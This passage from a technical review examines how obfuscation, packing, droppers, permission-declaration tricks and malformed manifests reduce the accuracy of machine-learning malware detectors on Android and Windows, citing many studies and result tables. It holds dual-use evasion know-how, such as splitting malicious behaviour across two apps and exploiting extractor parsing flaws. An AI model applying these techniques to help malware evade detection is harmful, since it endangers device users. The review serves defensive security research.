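Demontis and colleagues used DexGuard, a commercial product that protects legitimate apps from reverse engineering, to test how much of this matters in practice. They trained Drebin and several variants of it on 30,000 apps from the DREBIN collection. They then tested them on about 1,500 malware samples from two other collections, each obfuscated in seven ways, which made about 10,500 files. The seven ways were renaming, string encryption, reflection, class encryption, and three combinations that added one technique after another. Maiorca, Ariu and colleagues had used the same samples to test antivirus products, and found that the products had become better at resisting trivial obfuscation but that more complex changes still evaded them.

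At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1 percent of benign apps, every detector caught at least 90 percent of the obfuscated malware. Before obfuscation, the best variant caught just over 96 percent. Renaming, string encryption and reflection made little difference. Class encryption was the most effective single technique, mainly because it removed restricted calls and, to a lesser extent, suspicious ones. Demontis and colleagues attribute the high detection rates to the manifest features, which remained almost intact.

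Part of this robustness may come from the choice of test files. Some of the 1,500 samples were also in the DREBIN collection, so the detectors may have trained on undisguised versions of the same malware, with nearly the same manifest. DexGuard also makes no use of a detector's weights when it disguises code, whereas an attacker who knows those weights can concentrate on the features that matter. Demontis and colleagues simulated that case separately.

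### Why the result does not extend to packing

DexGuard's class encryption is partial. It leaves the entry points readable, and it does not encrypt classes that belong to components named in the manifest, because doing so would probably break the app. A packer has no such restriction, since its loader restores the whole program before any of it runs. Demontis and colleagues wrote that packers which load all of an app's classes dynamically "might completely evade static analysis", and left them out of their study.

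They gave two reasons for leaving out packing. Packing leaves traces, such as calls to the system functions that load classes, and a defender who finds these can run the app and watch what it does. They also regarded packing as a weakness of the features, which no learning algorithm can repair. Both reasons are fair in a study of learning algorithms, but leaving out packing means that the figure of 90 percent describes malware whose code was still partly visible. One of their variants, which used only manifest features, detected significantly less malware than the others even without obfuscation.

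Packing can change whether commercial antivirus engines flag an app. Meng and colleagues packed 15,595 malicious and benign apps and submitted them to the engines on VirusTotal. Packing an app also means signing it again, which alone can affect engines that recognise known files, so they measured the effect of a new signature separately. Tencent's engine stopped flagging 99.3 percent of the apps it had flagged before packing, compared with 6.6 percent after a new signature alone. ESET's engine, by contrast, flagged 99.9 percent of the apps it had passed before packing. Many engines labelled the apps only as packed, without identifying the malware inside. When the researchers built apps that only downloaded malicious code after starting, just one engine recognised them within a week.

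These engines are not machine learning models like Drebin, and VirusTotal may not run them as they run on a phone. But the effect is much larger than the loss of a few points in the DexGuard experiment. The engines also err in both directions, with some missing packed malware and others flagging packed apps in general.

### Later tests with free tools

More recent comparisons cover more detectors, but most use free obfuscation tools that also leave much of the code visible. Gao, Huang and colleagues applied eight techniques to 800 malicious and 800 benign apps in *A Comprehensive Study of Learning-based Android Malware Detectors under Challenging Environments*. Renaming classes lowered Drebin's F1 score the most, by 1.71 percent. As a control, they also disassembled and rebuilt each app without obfuscating it. This lowered the score by 0.21 percent, the same as string encryption and reflection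 each did, so neither technique had any effect beyond that of rebuilding the app.

The tool may have redirected few calls, which might explain the reflection result. In their measurements of the call graph, call indirection increased the number of links between functions by 19.5 percent, while reflection reduced it by only 0.17 percent. The reflection figure is a net change, because new calls to the reflection functions partly make up for the lost ones.

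Other kinds of detector did much worse. ImgDroid, which classifies apps from images of their code, lost 24.6 percent of its F1 score from the repackaging alone. A version of MaMaDroid, which records how often functions from one broad group call functions from another, lost 52.2 percent to call indirection, a technique that removes none of Drebin's features.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, found the same pattern. They trained 12 detectors on apps from 2011 to 2020, about a tenth of them malware, and tested them on 1,303 apps that their tool could obfuscate in all four chosen ways. The F1 scores of six of the detectors were:

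| Detector | Main features | No obfuscation | Renaming | Resource encryption | Code changes | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Manifest and code features | 73.2 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| XMal | Selected calls and permissions | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Kim et al. | Many kinds, including text in the code | 79.5 | 79.5 | 61.1 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| MaMaDroid | Call graph | 65.3 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 15.0 | 46.1 |
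| MsDroid | Call graph | 67.2 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 35.6 | 49.4 |
| DeepRefiner | Raw instructions | 69.2 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 29.7 | 61.2 |

XMal's score changed by less than a tenth of a point under every technique. Liu and colleagues explain that XMal relies on hand-picked calls, mostly to system functions, which the techniques they used mostly leave alone. An attacker who redirects system calls or packs the app can still hide these calls. Another method may remove a feature that these tools leave in place, so the table does not show which features an attacker has to keep.

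### When reflection reaches the system functions

The calls that matter most to detectors like Drebin are those to Android's own functions. The tests in *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2022) included hiding these calls. The paper's "structural changes" combine call indirection, useless extra code and reordering with reflection that hides calls both to the app's own code and to Android. Its encryption covers text, resources and native libraries (code compiled directly for the phone's processor). The next table gives the percentage of malware caught by each of four detectors, out of the eight tested.

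| Detector | Ordinary test apps | Renaming | Structural changes | Encryption | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 95.3 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 73.8 | 79.6 |
| DroidDet | 93.6 | 93.1 | 56.0 | 93.4 | 58.6 |
| MaMaDroid | 93.0 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 92.0 | 53.3 |
| BasicBlocks | 82.3 | 62.4 | 21.1 | 41.8 | 17.2 |

Drebin and DroidDet have opposite weaknesses. DroidDet, which relies on permissions and function calls, lost well over a third of its detections to the structural changes and almost none to encryption. Drebin lost nothing to the structural changes but more than 20 points to encryption. This is probably because Drebin also uses addresses and component names, so it still works when some of the calls are missing but detects less malware when the addresses are hidden.

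Drebin detected 79.6 percent of malware obfuscated with all three techniques together, the best result for a detector with a reasonable false alarm rate. HMMDetector caught 91.1 percent but flagged 77.9 percent of the benign apps. Even Drebin's false alarm rate rose from 4.3 percent on the ordinary test apps to 13.6 percent on obfuscated ones. Obfuscation may have removed features that indicated an app was benign, or the added decryption code may have looked suspicious, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The figures may also overstate the detectors' performance. Molina-Coronado and colleagues drew the apps for obfuscation at random from the collection that supplied the training data, so some may have been disguised copies of apps that the detectors had trained on.

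### The same technique in three tools

The 2025 study by Molina-Coronado and colleagues goes a step further and measures the features themselves. They started with 4,067 malicious and 4,749 benign apps without obfuscation, and processed them with three free tools: ObfuscAPK, DroidChameleon and AAMO. For each kind of feature, they compared an app's features before and after. For presence features, their measure is the number of features in both versions divided by the number in either:

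overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of features in the original app and B the set in the obfuscated one. They then trained a random forest on each kind of feature, using only undisguised apps, and calculated the same overlap for its verdicts. For function calls, the results in percent were:

| Technique | Tool | Overlap of features | Overlap of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call indirection | ObfuscAPK | 49.3 | 100 |
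| Call indirection | DroidChameleon | 71.8 | 100 |
| Call indirection | AAMO | 48.9 | 100 |
| Reflection | ObfuscAPK | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Reflection | DroidChameleon | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| Reflection | AAMO | 48.7 | 99.8 |

Added features also lower the overlap, so a low overlap does not prove that a tool removed anything. An app with 100 features that gains 103 and loses none has an overlap of 100/203, or 49.3 percent. Essentially this happened with call indirection. Two of the tools inserted their new functions into copies of Android's own code inside the app, and the extractor counted them as extra system functions. The original features remained, and no verdict changed.

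DroidChameleon's reflection redirects every call to any package on a fixed list, whereas ObfuscAPK and AAMO select calls more carefully. Of the three tools' reflection, only DroidChameleon's overturned most of the verdicts. It also reduced the overlap of permission features to 79.9 percent. Molina-Coronado and colleagues attribute this reduction to hidden calls to functions that need a permission, the side effect on derived features described above.

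Text in the code was the easiest kind of feature to hide. After encryption, the overlap of text features was 2.8 percent with ObfuscAPK and 0.9 percent with DroidChameleon, and the overlap of verdicts based on them fell to 29.6 and 7.8 percent. How well renaming hid component names again depended on the tool. The overlap was 99.9 percent with AAMO but only 21.9 percent with ObfuscAPK, which renames everything in the package by default. Renaming can therefore change part of the manifest as well.

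Not all of these changes strictly count as removing a feature, because the malware also has to keep working. The tools often failed to produce an app. ObfuscAPK succeeded with about 85 percent of the apps on average, DroidChameleon with 55 percent and AAMO with 28 percent. Molina-Coronado and colleagues add that all three tools sometimes alter library code they should leave alone, which may break the apps they do produce.

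Averaged over techniques and tools, the damage to complete detectors looks small. Drebin's detection rate fell from 91.4 to 87.6 percent. A detector that used only function calls fell from 92.8 to 85.8 percent, and one that combined calls with permissions and text fell from 92.0 to 88.9 percent. But these averages may understate the threat, because an attacker whose malware ObfuscAPK fails to disguise can try DroidChameleon, combine reflection with encryption, or pack the app. The study did not test combinations or packing.

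## Can an app hide the permissions it asks for?

When a packer hides all of an app's code, a static detector has to rely mostly on the manifest. The addition-only assumption is strongest here because Android itself has to read the manifest. Android Developers, Google's documentation for app developers, states that an app must declare in its manifest every permission it might request. Android grants low-risk permissions, such as internet access, when the user installs the app. For sensitive ones, such as reading contacts, Android 6.0 and later also asks the user while the app is running, but the app must still declare them in the manifest.

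An attacker can't encrypt the line that requests a permission, because Android reads it before the app could decrypt it. The attacker also can't rely on a phone that doesn't enforce permissions, because *9.1. Permissions*, part of the Android Open Source Project's rules for manufacturers, requires every device to enforce every permission.

Demontis and colleagues ruled out deleting permission requests because this "would limit the application functionality". They said the same of intent filters, the entries that list which messages an app responds to. Even their strongest simulated attacker could remove features only from the code. Nine years later, *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) set almost the same limit. Its attack hides function calls and addresses and renames components, but it never removes permissions or hardware declarations, only adds them.

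The argument is sound when the malware needs the permission, the same app must hold it, nothing else can replace it, and the extractor reads it correctly. Any of these conditions can fail.

### Permissions the malware does not need

Apps often request permissions they never use, partly because they inherit the requests of every library they include, as Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* warns. A request can also have no effect. CommonsWare's *Manifest Merger, maxSdkVersion, and a Missing Permission* (2018) describes an app whose request to write to storage did nothing on newer phones, because something, presumably a library, had limited it to old versions of Android. The request was still in the manifest, so an extractor that records only permission names would still record the permission as requested.

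An attacker can delete requests for permissions the malware doesn't need without breaking it. This lowers a detector's score only by the amount those permissions added, but that may be substantial. Berger, Hajaj and Dvir (2020), in *When the Guard failed the Droid*, found that 95.5 percent of their malware requested permission to read the phone's state, which was not among the most common requests in benign apps. A detector trained on such data will probably give that permission a high weight, and attackers could remove the request from malware that doesn't need it. They counted requests rather than uses, so their figures don't show how much malware could drop the permission.

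Android also lets apps do some tasks without a permission, and Android 17 (2026) adds more ways to do this. Android Developers calls the new contacts picker a "permission-free way" for apps to access a user's contacts. Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts* (2026) reported that Google's app store would reserve the full contacts permission for apps that cannot function without it.

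The contact picker is of little use to spyware because the user chooses which contacts to share. Malware that copies the whole address book in the background still needs permission to read contacts. If benign apps switch to the picker, requesting that permission will become stronger evidence that an app is malicious.

Hardware declarations are easier to delete than permissions. An app needs the camera permission to use the camera, while the hardware declaration mainly affects which phones Google Play offers the app to. Scano and colleagues never delete these declarations, but most malware would probably still work without them. Android 17 introduces an exception, because apps written for it can use the phone's neural processor only if they declare it.

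### A second app with its own manifest

An attacker cannot hide a permission by loading code dynamically, because code that an app downloads and runs inside itself has only the permissions that the installed app declared in its manifest. The app must also declare components such as screens and background services there, even if their code is encrypted.

Konfety is a family of Android malware used for advertising fraud. Zimperium's *Konfety Returns* (2025) describes a version that kept part of its code in an encrypted file and decrypted it at run time. Its manifest listed several components whose code was missing from the visible part of the app, and this mismatch prompted the analysts to look further. A detector could use as a side-effect feature whether an app declares a component that its visible code does not contain.

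A separate app is different because it has its own manifest and Android grants its permissions separately. A dropper is an app built to deliver another, malicious app. Securelist's *SoumniBot* (2024), from the security company Kaspersky, calls droppers "very popular" among criminals who attack mobile devices. DomainTools' *SpyNote Malware Part 2* (2025) reports on fake app store pages that spread SpyNote, a program that spies on phones and controls them remotely. The operator had added protection against analysis to the dropper, apparently to keep detectors from finding SpyNote itself.

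The dropper does not need permission to send text messages if only the second app sends them. In the SMS example, suppose the dropper contains only the URL and the second app has all three features. The dropper scores 1 and passes, while the second app scores 6. An app store that scans only the dropper misses the malware, but a scanner on the phone that checks every new app catches it. The attacker also has to persuade the user to install the second app, and the dropper may need permission to install apps, which is another side-effect feature.

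An attacker can evade a detector that scans every file by dividing the work between two apps. One app could read the contacts and pass them to another that has internet access. If the detector gives each of these permissions a weight of 2 and raises an alarm at 4, both apps pass, although a single app with both permissions would not. The defender can restore the score of 4 by merging the two feature vectors, with a one wherever either app has a one. Merging the vectors of all the apps on a phone would be useless, because the benign apps together request almost every permission. The defender therefore has to know which apps work together, for instance because one installed the other.

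### One broad power instead of several narrow permissions

Some Android services give an app so much access that it can do without several ordinary permissions. Accessibility services, which include screen readers for blind people, are the clearest case because they can read what other apps show on the screen. Android Developers' *Behavior changes* describes how Android notifies these services when the text in another app's input field changes. Malware that persuades a user to switch on such a service could read messages as they appear on the screen without requesting permission to read text messages, but it would miss messages that never appear there.

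An app that provides an accessibility service must still declare it in the manifest and protect it with a special permission, so that only Android can connect to it. That permission is attached to the service, not requested by the app. An extractor that lists only requested permissions therefore misses it, whereas Drebin would record the service's intent filter. A defender could combine the two routes into one feature, "can read text messages or provides an accessibility service", but this would cause more false alarms for legitimate screen readers.

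Android 17 may make this kind of replacement more attractive. Banks often send one-time passwords by text message, and most apps built for Android 17 must now wait three hours to read many of these messages, even if the user has granted the SMS permission. Criminals need the passwords immediately, but for now they can avoid the delay by building their malware for an older version of Android.

New versions of Android can also create features that attackers have to keep. Apps written for Android 17 need a permission to contact other devices on the local network, unless the user selects the device in a system menu. This requirement was optional in Android 16. Defenders therefore have to update their list of the permissions that each behaviour needs as Android changes.

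### Manifests that Android can read and analysis tools cannot

SoumniBot, a banking trojan aimed at users in South Korea, was built to keep extractors from reading its manifest correctly. Its zip archives contain false information about how the manifest is stored or how long it is. Some of its manifests also contain very long strings that Android skips but that can exhaust another program's memory. Android still installs the app. According to Securelist, even Google's tool for inspecting apps could not handle some of the files. Konfety uses similar tricks, which cause some tools to crash and others to ask for a password that does not exist.

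Such files are fairly common. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found almost 9,200 malware samples with tampered archive information between June 2023 and June 2024. It concluded that the usual analysis tools fail on these files because the tools are stricter than Android. A zip archive describes each file twice, and the tools require both descriptions to be valid. Android reads only one and, if that contains an unknown value, treats the file as uncompressed. Six common tools failed on Unit 42's test sample, but a newer one, apkInspector, extracted the manifest. Kaspersky's analysts also recovered SoumniBot's manifest by processing it much as Android does.

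The effect on the feature vector depends on what the extractor does when it can't read the manifest. If it stops with an error, the detector has no vector to classify and the operator must decide what to do with the file. Blocking it is reasonable, since an honest developer has little reason to produce such a manifest. If the extractor treats the manifest as empty, all the manifest features drop to zero. The packed SMS app, which otherwise scores 2 points for its permission plus the weight of the loader, then scores only the weight of the loader.

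### A valid request that the extractor missed

Berger and colleagues showed that an extractor can miss permissions even in a well-formed manifest. Since version 6.0, Android has had a second way to declare a permission, which applies only on phones with that version or later. Android Developers recommends it for updates that add a minor feature, so that users of older phones don't have to approve a new permission. Many Android detectors use Androguard, a free software library, as their extractor. The version that Berger and colleagues tested looked only for the original form, so it skipped every permission declared in the newer way.

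They rewrote the permission requests of about 5,900 malicious apps and tested Drebin and three detectors that use only permissions. Of these three, Kirin applies fixed rules about suspicious combinations of permissions, while PB-AMD and FAMOUS learn from examples. The table shows the percentage of malware each detector caught and the percentage of apps that started without crashing.

| Change to the manifest | Drebin | Kirin | PB-AMD | FAMOUS | Apps that started |
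|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 47.8 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 90 |
| Newer form for permissions that Drebin found suspicious | 71.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Newer form for permissions untypical of benign apps | 78.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Newer form for all permissions | 79.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Permissions and components altered in ways Android ignores | 16.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

Hiding every permission helped the attacker less against Drebin than hiding only the suspicious ones, probably because some permissions make an app look benign. Drebin still caught at least 71 percent of the malware in these three tests because it also checked the code and the rest of the manifest.

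We can learn little about removable features from the drop to 16.2 percent, even though it looks far worse. In that test, Berger and colleagues replaced requests with entries that Android doesn't recognise, or moved them to a place Android doesn't read. The apps lost the permissions and components along with the features, as Demontis and colleagues had predicted.

The tests of whether the malware still worked were weak. Each app ran for one second in an emulator, with nobody using it. To check that the apps were still malicious, the researchers confirmed that no more VirusTotal engines flagged them than before, but this measures evasion rather than behaviour. Android's documentation is better evidence that the first three changes preserve the malware, because it describes the newer form as a valid request on any phone running version 6.0 or later.

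An extractor that recognises both forms would defeat those three attacks, so the flaw was in the extractor, not in permissions as a feature. But similar flaws may appear whenever Android changes. *Android App Feature Extraction*, a 2024 review, notes that existing tools cannot fully analyse parts of app packages that newer Android versions introduced or altered. The version of Drebin that Demontis and colleagues used also relied on Androguard, so the detector behind the claim that permissions cannot be removed may have had the same flaw.

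### Which manifest features can count as retained

For each malicious behaviour, a defender can list every set of permissions and services that would let an app carry it out. A permission is necessary only if it belongs to all of these sets. For example, an app might need either the SMS permission or an accessibility service to read one-time passwords. Neither is necessary by itself, but the combined feature "has at least one of the two" is.

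A necessary permission is retained if the extractor φ also meets a condition:

φ_p(P) = 1 whenever Android could grant p to the app P

Any working variant of the malware must be able to obtain p from Android, so the extractor outputs a one for every such variant. This must hold on every version of Android the defender wants to protect. The argument also assumes that the malware does not break into Android, since an app that takes control of the system may no longer need permissions.

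If the malware consists of several apps, P₁ to Pₙ, only the merged vector is certain to contain the feature:

φ_p(P₁) OR φ_p(P₂) OR … OR φ_p(Pₙ) = 1

Drebin's four manifest feature sets meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Feature set | Can an attacker remove it? | When it can count as retained |
|---|---|---|
| Requested permissions | Yes, if unneeded, replaceable or moved to another app | The behaviour needs it, the extractor reads manifests as Android does, and the defender analyses the whole chain of apps |
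| Filtered intents | Sometimes | The app must react to a message while none of its code is running |
| Application components | The name, usually; the component, less easily | The feature records that a component of a certain type exists, not what it is called |
| Hardware components | Usually | Android refuses access without the declaration |

The entry for intent filters is less strict than Demontis and colleagues proposed, because a running app can register for some messages without listing them in its manifest. An app that has to start when the phone is switched on can't register for the startup message this way, because none of its code is running yet.

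Component names are the least reliable of the four. Demontis and colleagues thought they were hard to change automatically, because the names in the code have to match those in the manifest and the entry points have to stay the same. Scano and colleagues now rename components automatically in both places, although the manifest still has to declare them.

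## Can a Windows program hide the functions it imports?

A Windows program can call functions that its import table does not list. Windows uses the table to look up function addresses when the program starts, and does not check it again when the program calls a function. Android, by contrast, blocks an app from using the camera or the contacts unless its manifest requests the permission.

### What the import table is for

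A Windows program writes files and contacts servers by calling functions in system libraries. To call a function, it needs the function's address in memory, which differs between versions of Windows and usually changes when the computer restarts. The tools that build the program can't include this address in advance, so they store a table of library and function names in the program's file, with an empty slot for each function's address. When the program starts, Windows loads the libraries, finds the functions and writes their addresses into the slots. The program then calls the functions using these addresses.

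A program can also look up a function's address while it is running. It passes the function's name to a system function called GetProcAddress, which returns the address that Windows would otherwise have put in the slot. Honest developers use this for plug-ins, or for functions that only newer versions of Windows have. A call made this way does the same thing as a call through the table.

### Three versions of one program

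Suppose a malicious program downloads data with the function InternetOpenUrl and saves it with WriteFile. The table's first three columns show what an extractor would record from the program's import table, and the last column shows whether the name "WriteFile" is readable elsewhere in the file.

| Version | WriteFile | InternetOpenUrl | GetProcAddress | Name "WriteFile" elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
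| Ordinary imports | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run-time lookup of WriteFile | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Packed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Run-time lookup is the Windows counterpart of reflection. It removes the chosen import feature, such as WriteFile, but adds GetProcAddress as a side-effect feature. The function's name also stays in the file as text unless the attacker encrypts it. If the program already imported GetProcAddress, the only change to its import features is that WriteFile disappears.

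Packing replaces the whole import table. The packer compresses or encrypts the original program, including its import table, and stores it as data inside a new file, whose own table lists the functions the packer's loader needs. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) describes packing as the creation of a new program. The loader restores the original program and then looks up that program's functions itself. An extractor reads the new file's import table correctly, unlike the tools that failed on SoumniBot's manifest, but a better extractor would not help because the table mostly lists the loader's imports.

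Packers differ in how much of the original import table they leave. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reports that the popular packer UPX keeps one function from each library that the original program used, so an extractor can still identify the libraries but not most of the functions. More than 98 percent of the study's files packed with another packer, Petite, imported MessageBoxA, which displays a message window, compared with at most about 7 percent for five other packers. This import is a side effect of packing with Petite, so it reveals the packer and almost nothing about the program inside.

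### Does removing an import require the source code?

Gimenez and colleagues argue that removing imports requires the program's source code. For a single chosen import, the claim is reasonable, though "requires" is too strong. The program's compiled code calls WriteFile through its slot in the import table, so deleting the entry alone breaks the call. A developer with the source code can rewrite the call and rebuild the program. Anyone else has to alter the compiled instructions, which is harder but possible.

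The claim fails for packing, because a packer works on a finished program. Aghakhani and colleagues collected 50,724 Windows programs as finished files and made 341,444 packed versions, using nine commercial or free packers and a simple one of their own. They ran the packed programs in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and compared their file, network and registry activity with that of the originals. Of the packed programs, 94.56 percent still behaved like the originals. An attacker who needs only one working copy can test the result and try another packer if it fails.

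The packers often failed to produce a usable file. The share of malicious programs they could process ranged from 25 percent for PELock to 94 percent for Obsidium. Three packers, tElock, Themida and kkrunchy, left import features that were no longer useful for detecting malware. They processed 89, 80 and 46 percent of the malicious programs, respectively. The malicious programs had all been packed once already, so the results may differ for malware that its developer is packing for the first time.

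Packing gives an attacker less choice than editing about which import features to remove. It removes nearly all of them at once, including any that made the program look benign, and adds the loader's. The attacker can then restore chosen features by adding imports.

This also limits the guarantee that Gimenez and colleagues obtained with their 40 hand-picked features. The features include the number of imported functions and the number of keywords in those functions' names. They considered both numbers difficult to reduce automatically, but a packer can reduce them, so the guarantee does not hold against attackers who use one.

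### How common packing is

Companies also pack legitimate software, to make it smaller or to protect it from copying and reverse engineering. Aghakhani and colleagues studied files that a security company had analysed for customers over about three years up to 2018. They found that about 75 percent of the malware was packed, as were up to 50 percent of the benign programs. They also cite a study by Rahbarinia and colleagues of 3 million programs downloaded from the web in 2014, in which 58 percent of the malicious files and 54 percent of the benign ones used known packers. More than half of the 69 packers in that study appeared in both groups.

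Such rates depend heavily on how packing is detected. Aghakhani and colleagues applied several tools to the same 41,794 malicious files. PEiD and F-Prot, which detect known packers by their signatures, together identified 6 percent as packed. The security company's sandbox, which detects code that a program writes into memory and then runs, identified 64 percent, and a second tool that runs the program identified 67 percent. When the researchers examined 20 malicious files that every tool had missed, they found unpacking code in 18.

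Other methods overstate the rate. Compressed and encrypted data look random, so some tools treat a file as packed if its entropy, a measure of randomness, is high. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) reports that an entropy threshold wrongly marked about 1,700 unpacked programs as packed, and that signature tools still have trouble detecting packers missing from their databases.

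The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but packing is clearly common in both malware and legitimate software. A detector that flags every packed program would catch much of the malware but also flag a large share of legitimate programs.

### What a classifier learned from packed programs

Before 2020, published static detectors performed well on collections full of packed malware, although many researchers had assumed that packing would defeat them. One explanation was that the detectors had only learned to recognise packing. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this on 33,681 packed malicious programs, 12,647 packed benign programs and 4,396 unpacked benign programs, all first seen in 2017. They kept a program only if VirusTotal, a security company and, where available, the label in the EMBER collection agreed on whether it was malicious.

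Their extractor produced about 56,500 features in nine families:

- 19,168 imported functions and 4,305 imported libraries
- 16,900 pieces of readable text
- 13,000 sequences of six bytes
- 2,500 short sequences of processor instructions
- 570 properties of the file's sections, such as their size and entropy
- 66 values from the Rich header, a record of the tools that built the program
- 28 values from other headers
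- the size and entropy of the whole file

They first trained their main classifier, a random forest, on unpacked benign programs and packed malware. It wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of new unpacked benign programs but 23.4 percent of packed ones, so it had partly learned to treat packing as a sign of malware.

A more extreme test used four packers for the benign training programs and the other five for the malware, then swapped the packers for testing. The classifier's accuracy was only 0.01 to 12.57 percent, depending on how the packers were split, because it had mostly learned which packers went with malware.

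The outcome changed when both groups used the same packers. The next table shows the results, in percent, for classifiers trained on a single packer and on the other eight. "Import features used" is the number of imported functions that the single-packer classifier gave any weight.

| Packer | Import features used | False alarms, same packer | Missed malware, same packer | False alarms, unseen packer | Missed malware, unseen packer |
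|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petite | 769 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| PELock | 752 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| UPX | 750 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| MPRESS | 633 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| PECompact | 565 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 47.5 | 2.1 |
| Obsidium | 507 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 17.4 | 3.3 |
| tElock | 4 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 43.7 | 2.0 |
| Themida | 2 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| kkrunchy | 0 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 83.1 | 2.5 |

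The classifier separated malware from benign programs fairly well when its training data included programs packed with the same packer, even if that packer had removed nearly all the import features. It relied mainly on byte sequences and section properties. Of the 50 most important features for each packer, at most one was an imported function.

Where a packer does preserve imports, they can help identify malware. A classifier that used only imported functions correctly classified 89 percent of UPX-packed files. But an import that suggests malware with one packer can suggest a benign program with another. RegCloseKey, a function for working with the Windows registry, appeared in 53 percent of malicious and 16 percent of benign programs packed with Obsidium. With UPX, it appeared in 16 percent of malicious and 29 percent of benign programs. The difference may be partly because each packer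 failed on different files, but a single fixed weight for RegCloseKey cannot suit both groups.

### Unfamiliar packers and complete encryption

The right half of the table gives the false alarm rates for packers the classifier was not trained on. The rates stayed below 12 percent for five packers but rose to between 44 and 83 percent for PECompact, tElock and kkrunchy. An average would hide the high rates for those three.

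The most important features in these tests were byte sequences from the headers of CAB files, an archive format. In the original collection, 6,717 benign programs and 1,269 malicious ones contained these headers. Most packers leave them readable, so the classifier learned to treat them as evidence that a program is benign. Few of the files that PECompact and tElock could process had these headers. The problem with kkrunchy was that it removes version information that most other packers keep. Like the CAB headers, this information has little to do with what a program does.

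An unfamiliar packer can also hide malware. When the researchers trained the classifier on their own packed files and tested it on packed programs from the original collection, it missed about 42 percent of the malware. Malware authors often write their own packers, so this test is probably more realistic than the one that held back a single packer. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) similarly concludes that static models can classify packed files if the packers are not too novel and the training data represent them properly.

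The researchers' packer, AES-Encrypter, encrypts the entire program and attaches it to a loader that is always the same, so every packed file has an identical import table. A classifier trained on these files was still right 72.7 percent of the time, because benign programs in the collection tended to be larger, which affected file size and entropy. Without those two features, and with byte and text features selected from a balanced set of these files, accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

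Adding features after packing also helped malware evade detection. The researchers trained a classifier on packed and unpacked programs, with the same packers used for benign and malicious files, and it detected 2,494 malicious files. They then added text and byte sequences typical of benign programs to those files, an average of 34 features each, and 2,483 passed as benign. The classifier hadn't been trained to resist such additions, so the result doesn't show how well a hardened one would perform.

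### Commercial detectors in 2019

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious programs per packer to VirusTotal. They looked at six engines that VirusTotal or the engines' makers described as static machine learning detectors. Depending on the engine and packer, these flagged 67 to 92 percent of the benign programs and missed 9 to 34 percent of the malware.

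The first engine flagged 81.5 percent of the benign programs packed with PELock and 81.7 percent of the malicious ones. The two rates differed by less than two percentage points in all 60 combinations of engine and packer, so the verdicts gave almost no information about which packed programs were malicious.

Most of the packed malware still raised an alarm, which limits what an attacker gains from this, but it did so because the engines flagged packed programs in general. A company that wants to stop flagging legitimate packed software needs other evidence to detect packed malware. These figures describe the engines in 2019 and are not a reliable guide to current products, because the engines may have changed since and VirusTotal discourages using its service to compare products.

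### What newer studies and datasets add

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) reports more favourable results. It examined malware from a commercial feed without unpacking it, and found a weaker link between packing and static models' errors than one might expect. This is compatible with the 2020 results if the packers in the test files resembled those in the training files. The study does not show how the models would handle a packer chosen to defeat them.

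In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) reused the 2017 programs to see which features newer classifiers rely on. They compared packed malware with six mixtures of benign programs, from all unpacked to all packed. They then approximated each classifier with a small decision tree and examined the tree's most important features by hand. They judged 85 to 90 percent of these features to be traces of packing, compilers, certificates or embedded text, and found that imports contributed only marginally.

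When all the benign programs in the mixture were unpacked, the top feature in four of five runs was the text "QQSV", which corresponds to a common series of processor instructions that packing makes unreadable. When they were all packed, the classifier relied mostly on byte sequences from digital certificates. Increasing the share of packed benign programs therefore replaced one shortcut with another. However, a certificate can be legitimate evidence, and a small tree may misrepresent a complex classifier, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

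Newer public data do not yet let researchers measure the problem properly. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides features and labels for 3.2 million files from 2023 and 2024, most of them Windows programs. It tags 99,235 files with the name of a packer, about 6 percent of the malicious files. The tags come from the names that antivirus products gave the malware, so the 6 percent is not a packing rate. Benign files have no such tags, so researchers cannot use them to check whether a detector wrongly flags packed benign programs.

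The dataset's labeling rules may also reproduce the old bias. A file counts as benign only if no antivirus product flags it when rescanned, and as malicious if at least five unrelated products do. Aghakhani and colleagues used Themida to pack 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation, and more than ten products flagged 564 of them. Under the 2025 rules, legitimate programs like these could be excluded from the dataset or even labeled malicious.

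The new EMBER features record more traces of packing. They include 88 kinds of error or warning that occur while software parses a Windows file, because packed programs often fail to parse cleanly. Identifying the packer remains difficult. Averaged over 32 packer tags, Joyce and colleagues' classifiers found 67 percent of the tagged files, but only 21 percent of their identifications were correct. Aghakhani and colleagues had reached more than 99.99 percent with nine known packers in the laboratory. The newer test includes rare packers and less reliable tags, but it is closer to a defender's situation. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026) found that errors in identifying packers can worsen later malware classification.

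### A detector that uses only imports

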